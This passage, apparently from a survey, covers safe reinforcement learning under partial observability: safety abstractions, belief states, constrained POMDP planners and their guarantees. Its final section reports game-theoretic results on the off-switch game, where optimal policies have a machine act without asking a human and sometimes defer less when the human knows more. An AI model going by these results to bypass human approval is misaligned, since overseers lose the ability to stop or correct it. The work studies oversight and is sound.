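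The AlwaysSafe algorithm uses an abstraction of the state to check safety and the full state to earn reward. Simão and colleagues point out that much of a state is often irrelevant to safety. For example, a mobile robot's target location affects its reward but not the danger from nearby stairs. They assume that an expert supplies a correct model of the safety-relevant part, including its transition probabilities and costs.

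When separate variables describe the state, a simple procedure finds this part. It starts with the variables that directly affect the cost, adds every variable that influences them, and repeats until there are none left to add. At the junction, the procedure would keep the robot's position and the sign, and drop the contents of the parcel.

Before each training run, the agent computes two policies. The abstract policy uses only the safety-relevant variables, and the expert's model shows that it meets the cost limit from the first run. The full policy uses all variables and can earn more, but it relies on transition probabilities that the agent is still learning. To encourage exploration, the algorithm computes the full policy with the most favourable probabilities that fit the data, which can understate the risk. In the two-state problem, if the data allow the probability of state 1 to be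 as low as 0.8, the agent would choose the costly action there with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Its true expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.125, or about 0.113, which exceeds the limit.

AlwaysSafe therefore tests the full policy under the least favourable probabilities that fit the data. If the policy fails, the agent uses the abstract policy for that run. One variant lowers the cost limit used for planning until the full policy passes. Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy used during training exceeds the limit on expected cost.

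Experiments on three small problems compared AlwaysSafe with an algorithm that has no safety model. In a 24-cell grid with a cliff, the other algorithm exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of runs, while AlwaysSafe stayed within it. In the other two problems, only the variant with the lowered limit safely reached the best possible reward. The cliff result depended on a lot of prior knowledge. Every variable in that grid affects the cost, so the safety model was the complete model of movement and cost, and only the reward was left to learn.

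Despite its name, AlwaysSafe guarantees only that a policy's expected cost is within the limit, so a "safe" agent in the two-state problem still takes the costly action in one run out of ten. The proof also requires the expert's model to be exact and the agent to observe the true state.

### From states to histories

An agent that cannot observe the true state has to compress its history into an agent state instead. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) defines when this compression loses nothing. An agent state is an information state if it predicts the expected reward of each action and the next agent state as accurately as the whole history does. These are the two conditions of bisimulation, with histories in place of states.

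The full history is always an information state, and the belief state is one in a POMDP. Some problems have a much simpler one. Suppose a machine wears out unobserved and an operator occasionally pays to inspect it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. The operator can compute it without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

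Like bisimulation, this definition refers only to reward. If both turns at the junction earn the same reward, a record of how far the run has progressed is a perfect information state. Subramanian and colleagues also give a stricter version, in which z must predict the next observation. Under that version, the robot would have to remember the sign, provided its sensors register a fall. Training an agent to predict observations therefore gives some protection even without a safety cost. But the agent must also predict everything irrelevant it sees, such as a flickering television screen.

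A learned agent state will meet these conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues call z an approximate information state if, for every history and action, two errors stay within fixed limits:

- The predicted reward differs from the true expected reward by at most ε.
- The predicted probabilities of the next agent state differ from the true ones by at most δ, according to some measure of distance between probability distributions.

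Now let the agent follow a policy π that is optimal in the learned model. If rewards are bounded, the theorem guarantees at every time t and for every history h_t that

|V(h_t) − V^π(h_t)| ≤ 2α, with α = (ε + γ ρ(V̂) δ) / (1 − γ)

Here V(h_t) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could earn from that point on, and V^π(h_t) is what π earns. V̂ is the corresponding estimate from the learned model. The factor ρ(V̂) converts errors in probability into errors in value. For total variation distance, which Subramanian and colleagues define as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ(V̂) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V̂. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors from all future steps, giving later steps less weight. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the model's estimate may be too low by α for the best policy and too high by α for the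 chosen one.

### The error bound applied to a safety limit

To apply this result to safety, an engineer can replace the reward with the safety cost. Subramanian and colleagues also prove a version for any fixed policy, in which the model's prediction is wrong by at most α. So if the model predicts an expected cost of zero, the true expected cost is at most α.

Take γ = 0.99 and errors of ε = δ = 0.001 per step. The first part of α is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which is already as large as the expected-cost limit of 0.1 used earlier. The second part depends on how much the predicted cost can vary:

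| What happens after an accident | Range of total discounted cost | Largest ρ(V̂) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues | 0 to 100 | 50 | 5.05 |
| The run ends | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

So even when the model predicts no accidents, the theorem cannot confirm a limit of 0.1 in either case. If accidents end the run, the per-step errors would have to fall to about 0.0007 to confirm that limit, and to about 0.000007 to confirm a limit of 0.001.

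The same errors matter much less for reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can be as high as 100, and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 2α, or about 10. Many designers would accept losing up to a tenth of the maximum reward, but a safety limit is usually a tiny fraction of the possible cost.

The bound describes the worst case, so the agent may be far safer than it suggests. But the theorem also requires the errors to be small for every history, whereas training typically reduces an average error over the histories the agent encounters. In the junction example, the robot passes sign A in 90% of runs on its usual route, and an agent state without the sign predicts a cost of 0.1 for turning left. This prediction is off by 0.1 after A and by 0.9 after B. The average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but ε has to be 0.9. Using the average in the formula would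 understate the error by a factor of five.

### Rare disasters

If a disaster has a cost of 1, a limit on expected cost caps the disaster's probability only at the limit itself. With a limit of 0.15, the disaster could still happen in 15% of runs, so the limit is little help to an operator who can tolerate only one disaster in 10,000 runs. A limit of 5.05 does not restrict the probability at all, because it is above 1.

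How the cost is recorded can weaken the limit further. If every broken rule costs 1, an agent that scrapes a wall in one run out of ten has the same expected cost as an agent that kills someone equally often. Discounting, which the error theorem requires, also reduces the cost of disasters that happen late in a run.

One alternative is to drop probabilities and consider every possible outcome. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) takes this approach and bounds the loss in worst-case performance. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) extends it to tasks without a fixed end. The agent state must predict the set of possible costs and next agent states. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the predicted one, which is the largest distance from any point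 in either set to the nearest point in the other.

At the junction, a left turn after sign A has only one possible cost, 0. Without the sign, the possible costs are 0 and 1, so the Hausdorff distance between these two sets is 1. It stays at 1 however rarely the robot passes sign B, whereas an average error would shrink towards zero. The 2023 paper that introduced the method describes its reinforcement learning example as a toy problem and leaves training neural networks for realistic tasks to future research.

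### Learned models with measured errors

All of these bounds require the model's error, but a learning agent does not know the true probabilities needed to compute it. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that most methods for merging states lack the theoretical tools to show whether they preserve the optimal policy, especially when the agent learns the abstraction. Since 2021, Florent Delgrange and several co-authors have worked on this problem by estimating a learned model's error from simulations.

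*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) trains a neural network to map each state to one of a finite number of latent states, along with a latent model that predicts transitions between them. The latent model is small enough for a verification algorithm to analyse. The paper derives bounds on how far this model can differ from the real environment. The bounds cover labels, such as "unsafe", and the discounted probability of reaching labelled states, so they apply to safety as well as reward.

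The error measure in this work is the transition loss. In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues define it as the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the real probabilities of the next latent state and those the latent model predicts, averaged over the states the agent visits. According to *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), a small loss implies that real states behave, on average, much like their latent counterparts.

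*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to longer tasks, in which a robot must cross a building without hitting moving obstacles. The designers supply a map of how the rooms connect, but no model of what happens inside them. For each room and exit, the agent learns a latent model and a policy for reaching the exit safely. A planning algorithm then chooses the exits, and the guarantees for the rooms combine into one for the whole route. In a grid world and a version of the video game Doom, the controller succeeded with high probability, and the latent models' predictions were close to the observed results. A standard deep Q-learning agent struggled to find a working policy.

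The preprint of *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) describes how to estimate the errors. The agent runs in a simulator, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the measured frequencies are likely to be from the true ones. With this bound, confirming small errors takes many samples, about 1.5 million independent ones for 95% confidence that a true average is no more than 0.001 above the measured one.

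The average loss can still be low when the model is wrong about a rare danger. If a dangerous situation makes up one visit in 1,000, the transition loss can be 0.001 even when the latent model is completely wrong about that situation. The average also depends on the policy, as the learned risk at the junction did, so engineers have to estimate it again whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

The guarantee applies to the discounted probability of reaching the exit without first entering a bad state, which can understate how safe the robot is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that always reaches the exit safely after 50 steps scores 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. From that score alone, we can conclude only that the probability of a collision before the exit is at most 0.39, although the true probability is zero.

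### What designers must already know

One objection to these results is that designers must already know what affects safety to build a safety-preserving abstraction, and many accidents happen because designers overlooked something. The objection applies most directly to AlwaysSafe, which needs both the relevant variables and an exact model of how they behave. Simão and colleagues reply that typical applications of reinforcement learning require a thorough understanding of safety anyway. Without it, an agent would have to find the dangers by trying random actions. They expect the algorithm to remain useful when the safety model is only partly known, but their proofs do not cover that case.

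Designers can try to discover the relevant variables from data. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a sample of tasks, finds which variables matter in each, and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one. The rule is cautious, but they acknowledge that the selected variables may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. A small sample is likely to miss a variable that matters only in rare emergencies.

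The latent models of Delgrange and colleagues require less knowledge about causes, because designers only have to mark which states are bad and the network can learn which features predict them. However, the method needs a simulator that reproduces the dangers, since a hazard missing from the simulator will also be missing from the measured error. This only partly answers the objection. Recognising a fall in a simulator is easier than listing everything that could cause one, but someone still has to include hazards such as stairs in the simulator.

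The method also assumes that the network's input has the Markov property. A robot trained in a simulated version of the junction could learn that the sign matters if its input included the sign. If its input were only the current camera image, marking the stairs as bad would not help, because the robot would not remember the sign.

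## Belief states and the cost of exact guarantees

A robot that forgets the sign needs an agent state that keeps everything its history reveals about the hidden state. In a POMDP, the belief state keeps exactly this information, so an agent that computes it never confuses two histories that require different predictions. But finding the best or safest response to a belief can require an enormous amount of computation, and for some questions no algorithm exists. The belief is also correct only if the agent has a correct model of the world and its sensors.

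### The full definition of a POMDP

The model dates from the 1960s, when Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied Markov processes whose state the controller cannot fully observe. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed how to compute the best policy for a limited number of steps, with machine maintenance as their example. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this work from operations research into AI. Their definition keeps the four components of an MDP, which are the states S, the actions A, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the expected rewards R(s, a). Because the states are hidden, it adds two more:

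- Ω, the set of observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

To account for safety, a designer adds a cost C(s, a). The agent also needs a starting belief b₀, which gives the probability of each state before the first observation.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which is its state-construction module, and a policy that acts on the belief. After each action a and observation o, the estimator replaces the old belief b with

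b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is a prediction that adds up all the ways the agent could have arrived in s′, weighted by how probable each starting state was. The factor O(s′, a, o) then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

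Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three squares that look alike, moves east and does not see the goal. The predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Not seeing the goal rules out the third, and dividing the rest by 0.667 gives a new belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the robot is on the last square with probability 0.736.

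The update uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation. The probability of that observation also depends only on the old belief and the action. So the present belief and action determine how likely each possible next belief is, and the earlier history adds nothing. The belief therefore has the Markov property, and the agent always knows its own belief. This turns the POMDP into a fully observed MDP whose states are probability distributions. The expected safety cost of an action in this new MDP is

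C(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) C(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding formula for reward may seem strange, because the agent appears to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that if the model is correct, the belief gives the true probability of each state, so the formula gives the true expected reward. The same reasoning applies to the safety cost, again only if the model is correct.

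### A sign that the robot can misread

The robot at the junction has so far read its sign perfectly. Suppose now that it reads the sign correctly 90% of the time, and that it may stop at the junction and wait for help instead of turning. Signs A and B are again equally frequent. After one reading of "A", the belief in A is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the robot reads the sign twice and the errors are independent, both readings are right in 81% of runs and both are wrong in 1%. The readings therefore agree in 82% of runs, and the robot's belief that they are right is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. In the other 18%, they disagree and the belief returns to 0.5.

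The table compares a robot that must always turn with one that turns only if its belief in one of the signs is above 0.95.

| Readings | May the robot stop? | Falls | Stops | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| One | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two | No | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Two | Yes | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Three | No | 2.8% | 0% | 97.2% |

Taking more readings and allowing the robot to stop can each reduce falls, but readings take time and stopping can prevent deliveries. If the robot must turn, a second reading doesn't help, because the robot has to guess whenever the two disagree. It needs a third reading to decide by majority. If the robot may stop but has only one reading, its belief never reaches 0.95, so it never falls but also never delivers anything. With two readings and permission to stop, it falls in 1% of runs and needs help in 18%.

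The robot could also back up after a disagreement and take two more readings, repeating this until a pair agrees. It would then deliver in 98.8% of runs and fall in 1.2%, taking 2.4 readings on average. A POMDP planner can find such a plan without special instructions because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. An agent that kept only the most probable state could not do this, since it would have no record of how uncertain it was.

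### Penalties, cost limits and chance limits

The designer could derive the 0.95 threshold from a penalty for falling. If the reward is 1 for a delivery, 0 for a stop and −k for a fall, then turning left with belief b in sign A has an expected reward of b − k(1 − b). This is positive when b is above k/(1 + k), which is 0.95 for k = 19. But with two readings, the robot behaves the same way for every penalty between 1 and 81, and falls in 1% of runs. Just below 1, it turns even when the readings disagree and falls in 10% of runs. Just above 81, it never turns. The designer therefore cannot work out the risk of a fall from the size of the penalty alone.

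A constrained POMDP avoids this by limiting the expected safety cost directly. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* defines it, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

maximum E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where r_t and c_t are the reward and safety cost at step t. Many algorithms for this problem still use a penalty internally, but they adjust it automatically, raising it when the expected cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) describes planners that do this while the agent is running, by simulating possible futures from its current history.

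A chance-constrained POMDP instead limits the probability of an accident over the whole run, given the starting belief. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConstrainedZero* that users find this limit intuitive because industries such as aviation often state requirements as a target failure probability. At the junction, a run has at most one fall, so the two kinds of limit are equivalent when there is no discounting.

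Both limits are averages over everything the agent might observe, so the agent can take large risks after some observations if its average risk stays low. With a limit of 5% and two readings, the robot's best policy is to turn whenever the readings agree, which uses 1% of risk, and to use the other 4% on turns after the readings disagree. It turns after a disagreement with probability 0.44, and half of these turns end on the stairs. This policy satisfies both kinds of limit and raises deliveries from 81% to 85%, but the robot sometimes turns when its readings imply an even chance of falling.

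*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) concludes that a cost limit averaged over observations and the policy's random choices is not enough to assure safety. A designer can be stricter and apply the 5% limit to each belief separately. The robot must then stop after every disagreement, as it does under the rule with the 0.95 threshold.

### Limits on what an algorithm can decide

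An exact planner has to compare complete plans, each of which specifies a first action, then a next action for every possible observation, and so on. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Smallwood and Sondik showed how to organise the comparison. Each plan's value, plotted against the belief, is a straight line (or a flat surface if there are more than two hidden states), and the best achievable value at any belief is the height of the highest line or surface there. Kaelbling and colleagues discard plans that are not best for any belief, which usually removes a great many in practice.

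No such shortcut is likely to work for every model. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The fully observed problem takes only polynomial time, so its difficulty grows far more slowly with the size of the model. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation, so a small robot probably could not run one even if a supercomputer had spent a year preparing it.

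For a safety guarantee over a fixed number of steps, an exact answer therefore exists but may be too hard to compute. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy remains hard even when the agent is restricted to policies with a short description, and that even computing the expected total reward of a single given policy of this kind is hard in general.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that when the number of steps isn't fixed, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether a policy of the required quality exists. Their result covers several objectives, including avoiding certain states, which matters most for safety. So no algorithm can always determine correctly whether a given POMDP has a policy that keeps the lifetime probability of an accident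 within a given limit. For undiscounted objectives, even an approximate answer is impossible in general.

Guarantees about particular policies are still possible. Once an engineer fixes a policy with finite memory, the POMDP and the memory together form an ordinary Markov chain, and a computer can calculate its probability of reaching an unsafe state. The engineer can try many policies and keep one whose probability is low enough. If the search fails, however, the theorem implies that no general procedure can always tell whether a safe policy exists.

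Discounting also makes approximation possible. With γ = 0.99 and a safety cost of at most 1 per step, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total, so a planner can ignore it and solve a finite problem. However, operators care about lifetime risk, which the discounted total does not measure.

### The price of certainty

It is easier to decide whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 than whether it can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a given limit, even though the first guarantee is stricter. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) study the probability-1 case in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*. For safety, this guarantee is equivalent to never reaching an unsafe state in any possible run, so it depends on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities. The agent can therefore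 replace its belief with the belief support, which is the set of hidden states that its history has not ruled out. Some shields also use the belief support.

A model has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many sets of states, so an algorithm can check every set. The number of sets grows exponentially, from about 1,000 for ten hidden states to about 10¹⁵ for fifty. In the worst case, every algorithm takes exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that the agent may need an exponential amount of memory.

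The example has several loops whose lengths are the prime numbers 2, 3, 5 and so on. The agent enters one of the loops at random and cannot see which. At each step it has an even chance of returning to the start, which it can see. Each loop has its own numbered action, which is fatal at the last position of that loop and harmless everywhere else. One extra action is safe only at the last position of a loop.

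To stay safe, the agent counts its steps. If a loop's length does not divide the count, that loop's numbered action is safe. If every loop's length divides the count, only the extra action is safe. With ten loops there are 129 positions, but the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230.

The agent needs almost all of this memory for very unlikely runs, because an exact guarantee must cover every possible run. The probability of staying in a loop for 20 steps is about one in a million, so an agent that stopped counting at 20 would rarely fail on any one visit.

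Requiring an exact safety guarantee can also prevent the agent from doing anything useful. If each reading at the junction can be wrong, no number of readings rules out either sign. Either turn could therefore be fatal, and the only policy that is certain to be safe is to stop every time.

For some other goals, limiting the agent to finite memory makes it decidable whether the agent can succeed with probability 1. One such goal is to stay out of a danger zone permanently after some initial period. The problem is undecidable for this goal if memory is unlimited, but *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that an algorithm can solve it in exponential time if memory is finite.

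### What recent planners guarantee instead

Practical planners give up exactness and offer different things in its place. Moss and colleagues built ConstrainedZero, a planner that aims to meet a chance limit. It trains a neural network on simulated runs to estimate the value of a belief, the most promising actions and the probability of a future failure. To choose an action, it runs a tree search some steps ahead and uses the network's estimates for everything beyond those steps.

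Moss and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks. An agent had to find its position with a noisy sensor, an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft, and an operator had to store carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The failure targets were 1%, 1% and 5%, and the measured rates over 100 runs each were 1%, 0% and 5%. A version that rejected any action with an estimated risk above the target failed in 66%, 3% and 69% of runs.

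The successful version adjusts its threshold during the search, raising it when estimated risks are higher than expected so that at least one action always remains available. The agent can therefore choose an action whose estimated risk is above the target. Moss and colleagues concede that the agent may then deviate from the desired safety level, although fixed thresholds do not guarantee that level either. So the evidence that the targets are met is experimental, and it comes from only 100 runs. An aircraft with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%. Supporting the 1% target with 95% confidence would take 299 runs without a failure.

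The network also brings back aliasing, because its input summarizes the belief using only averages and spreads. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certainly on either the fourth or the seventh floor. If both are equally likely, the average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A robot that is probably on the fifth or sixth floor, with some chance of being on a floor further away, can have the same average and standard deviation. The network would have to give both robots the same failure estimate, even if only the seventh floor had an open lift shaft.

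*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* offers a theorem for agents that learn without a known model. Its agent uses the last l actions and the observations around them as if they were the state. The paper proves that this changes the expected discounted cost of any such policy by at most

2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

if the safety cost is at most 1 per step. Here κ describes how quickly old information loses its influence. For any two histories, adding the same action and observation to both must shrink the difference between their beliefs by at least the factor 1 − κ. An agent that plans with a limit lowered by the amount of the error then meets the original limit as well.

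The junction does not satisfy this assumption for any κ above zero. After one reading of the sign, the robot's belief in A is 0.9 in some runs and 0.1 in others. Arriving at the junction gives the robot no new information about the sign, so the two beliefs still differ by 0.8 however long the corridor is. The theorem therefore excludes exactly the problems where an old observation stays important.

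Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee requires long windows. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, the error falls below an expected-cost limit of 0.1 only when the window length l reaches 18. The paper's small grid world has five observations and four actions, which gives more than 10²⁴ possible windows of that length. The worst case may be far from typical, and longer windows improved the results in the paper's experiments. But the learning guarantee also applies only to the average over all the policies that the agent tries during training. Half of them could have an expected cost of 0.2 and half a cost of zero, and the average would still meet the limit. The paper acknowledges that neither the individual policies nor the final one has a guarantee.

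### When the sensor model is wrong

All of these methods start from the belief or an approximation of it, which the agent computes from T and O. If T or O is wrong, the agent can be confidently mistaken. Suppose the sign has faded, so the robot now reads it correctly only 70% of the time, while its model still uses 90%. Two readings are then both right in 49% of runs and both wrong in 9%, and they disagree in the other 42%. Whenever they agree, the robot computes a belief of 0.988 and turns. It falls in 9% of runs, nine times as often as its model predicts.

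The correct belief after two agreeing readings would be 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. A robot with the right model and the same threshold would have stopped every time. The update formula worked as intended in both cases, so checking the software would not reveal the problem. The objection is stronger for language-model agents with a belief module that estimates probabilities in text, because usually nobody has specified T or O for them.

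Researchers have responded by planning for a range of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains the idea for agents that observe the state. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) applies this to hidden states. It uses an interval for each probability and looks for a finite-memory policy that minimises the worst-case expected cost. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) had already computed robust policies of this kind for well-known test problems. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) describes the planning problem as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities.

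At the junction, a designer might assume an accuracy anywhere between 70% and 90% and allow falls in at most 1% of runs. Turning after two agreeing readings no longer meets this limit, because its worst case is 9%. Turning only when four readings all agree does meet it, with a worst case of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If the accuracy is really 90%, the robot delivers in 66% of runs instead of 81%. If the accuracy is 60%, outside the assumed range, the robot falls in 2.6% of runs and the guarantee fails, so a robust policy still depends on an assumption about the sensor, though a weaker one.

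*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* lets the probabilities in its uncertainty set vary separately for each state and action, which simplifies the computation. But fog would simultaneously make both signs harder to read. A set that treats the signs separately also contains combinations of probabilities that never occur, and planning for these can make the agent more cautious than necessary.

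*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from a finished policy and a required level of performance, then computes how far the sensor may deviate from its model before the policy falls short. For the rule with two readings and a limit of 5% falls, the sensor must be at least 77.6% accurate. An engineer can compare this figure with test data without choosing an uncertainty set in advance.

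### Predictions without hidden states

The robot could notice the faded sign by itself. Its model predicts that two readings disagree in 18% of runs, so 42 disagreements in 100 runs would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

But observations do not always reveal such errors. Suppose dirt sometimes covers part of the sign, so both readings tend to be wrong together. Each reading is right 70% of the time, both are right in 61% of runs, both are wrong in 21%, and they disagree in 18%. Every combination of readings is then exactly as frequent as in the robot's model, which assumes two independent readings at 90% accuracy, but the robot falls in 21% of runs.

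In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative that removes hidden states from the model. A predictive state representation describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations, given actions the agent might take. Each sequence of actions and observations is called a test. A finite POMDP never needs more of these predictions than it has hidden states, so the representation can be just as compact. Its main advantage is that every number in it refers to something the agent can observe and therefore check.

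For the robot, one test could be to turn left and see whether it falls. After two readings of "A", the predicted probability of a fall is 1.2% with independent errors at 90% accuracy and 26% with the dirty sign. A model that includes this test can distinguish the two cases, although the readings alone cannot. But the robot has to make the turn to learn the difference from experience. Twenty attempts would probably be enough, and with the dirty sign the robot would fall on the stairs in about five of them.

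## A game-theoretic result: accepting shutdown when neither side sees everything

Many plans for safe AI rely on a person being able to stop the machine if its internal state is wrong. This fallback fails if the machine prevents the person from stopping it. Researchers have proved that a machine with the same goals as a rational person has no incentive to do so, but the proof assumes that the person knows whether the machine's action would be good. When each side has only part of the relevant information, the best joint plan can require the machine to act without asking.

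### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove this reason. In their game, a machine can take one action, which is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, and the machine moves first. It has three options:

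- It can act at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 80% to U = 10 and 20% to U = −20. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because a rational human blocks the action when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the human is rational. Its advantage over the better of them is

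Δ = min{P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is what the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the second is what it would give up by acting at once. In the example, Δ = min{8, 4} = 4. The advantage is positive whenever the machine considers both a good and a bad outcome possible, and it shrinks to zero as the machine becomes certain.

Human error can cancel the advantage of waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They model an error-prone human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, waiting in the numerical example is still worth 5.4. With β = 20, the human blocks the good action 38% of the time and allows the harmful one 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.9,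 which is less than acting at once.

### The File Deletion Game

A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* mentions that the human and the machine may have different information about the world, but the model's human always knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A hidden state determines the payoff, as in a POMDP, and each side receives its own observation of that state. The options are unchanged, and both sides still share one payoff.

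Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The machine has obtained code for the job and has checked whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The human knows the version but not the type of code, and the machine knows the type of code but not the version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays:

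| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, approving would give the human an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. This is aliasing on the human's side, because on version 1.0 she receives the same request whether the code would delete her files or crash her computer.

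The human and the machine can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's answer only when the code is modern. The human gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

The machine does better not to ask about legacy code. The human refuses to let it run on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails, so the average payoff is −½ if the machine asks and 1 if it doesn't.

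If either side knew both facts, the average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is 0.25 more than they get when the machine acts without asking. The difference comes from running legacy code on version 2.0, which the human would have refused if she had known the code type. If the payoff for that failure were −4 instead of −1, the machine's best policy would be to switch itself off whenever it found legacy code, still without asking the human.

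### More information, less deference

If the machine's observation adds nothing to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the machine always wait. The original game is a case of this kind. If the human's observation adds nothing to the machine's, some optimal pair has the machine never wait. Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, giving the human more information or the machine less does not always make the machine wait more.

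Their first counterexample has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| Human's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she cannot distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. She refuses on both and approves on 2.0. The machine does best to wait with either type of code, and the expected payoff is 1.

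If the human can now see the full version number, she can approve on 1.1, which gains 3 whenever the code is type B. But if the machine also asks about type A, she approves it on 1.1, where it does harm, and refuses it on 1.0, where it would help. The machine therefore does better to run type A without asking, so it defers to her less even though she has more information. The expected payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine always asks.

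The second counterexample shows that a machine with less information can also defer less. The machine fixes bugs for a programmer. It waits when there are few or some bugs and acts unasked when there are many. If it can no longer distinguish "some" from "many", it acts unasked in both cases and waits only when there are few.

### Limited communication

Communication fully solves the problem in the File Deletion Game. If the machine can tell the human which type of code it has, it can always wait, and the payoff reaches 2. In general, a machine that can report its whole observation can always defer to the human without lowering the payoff.

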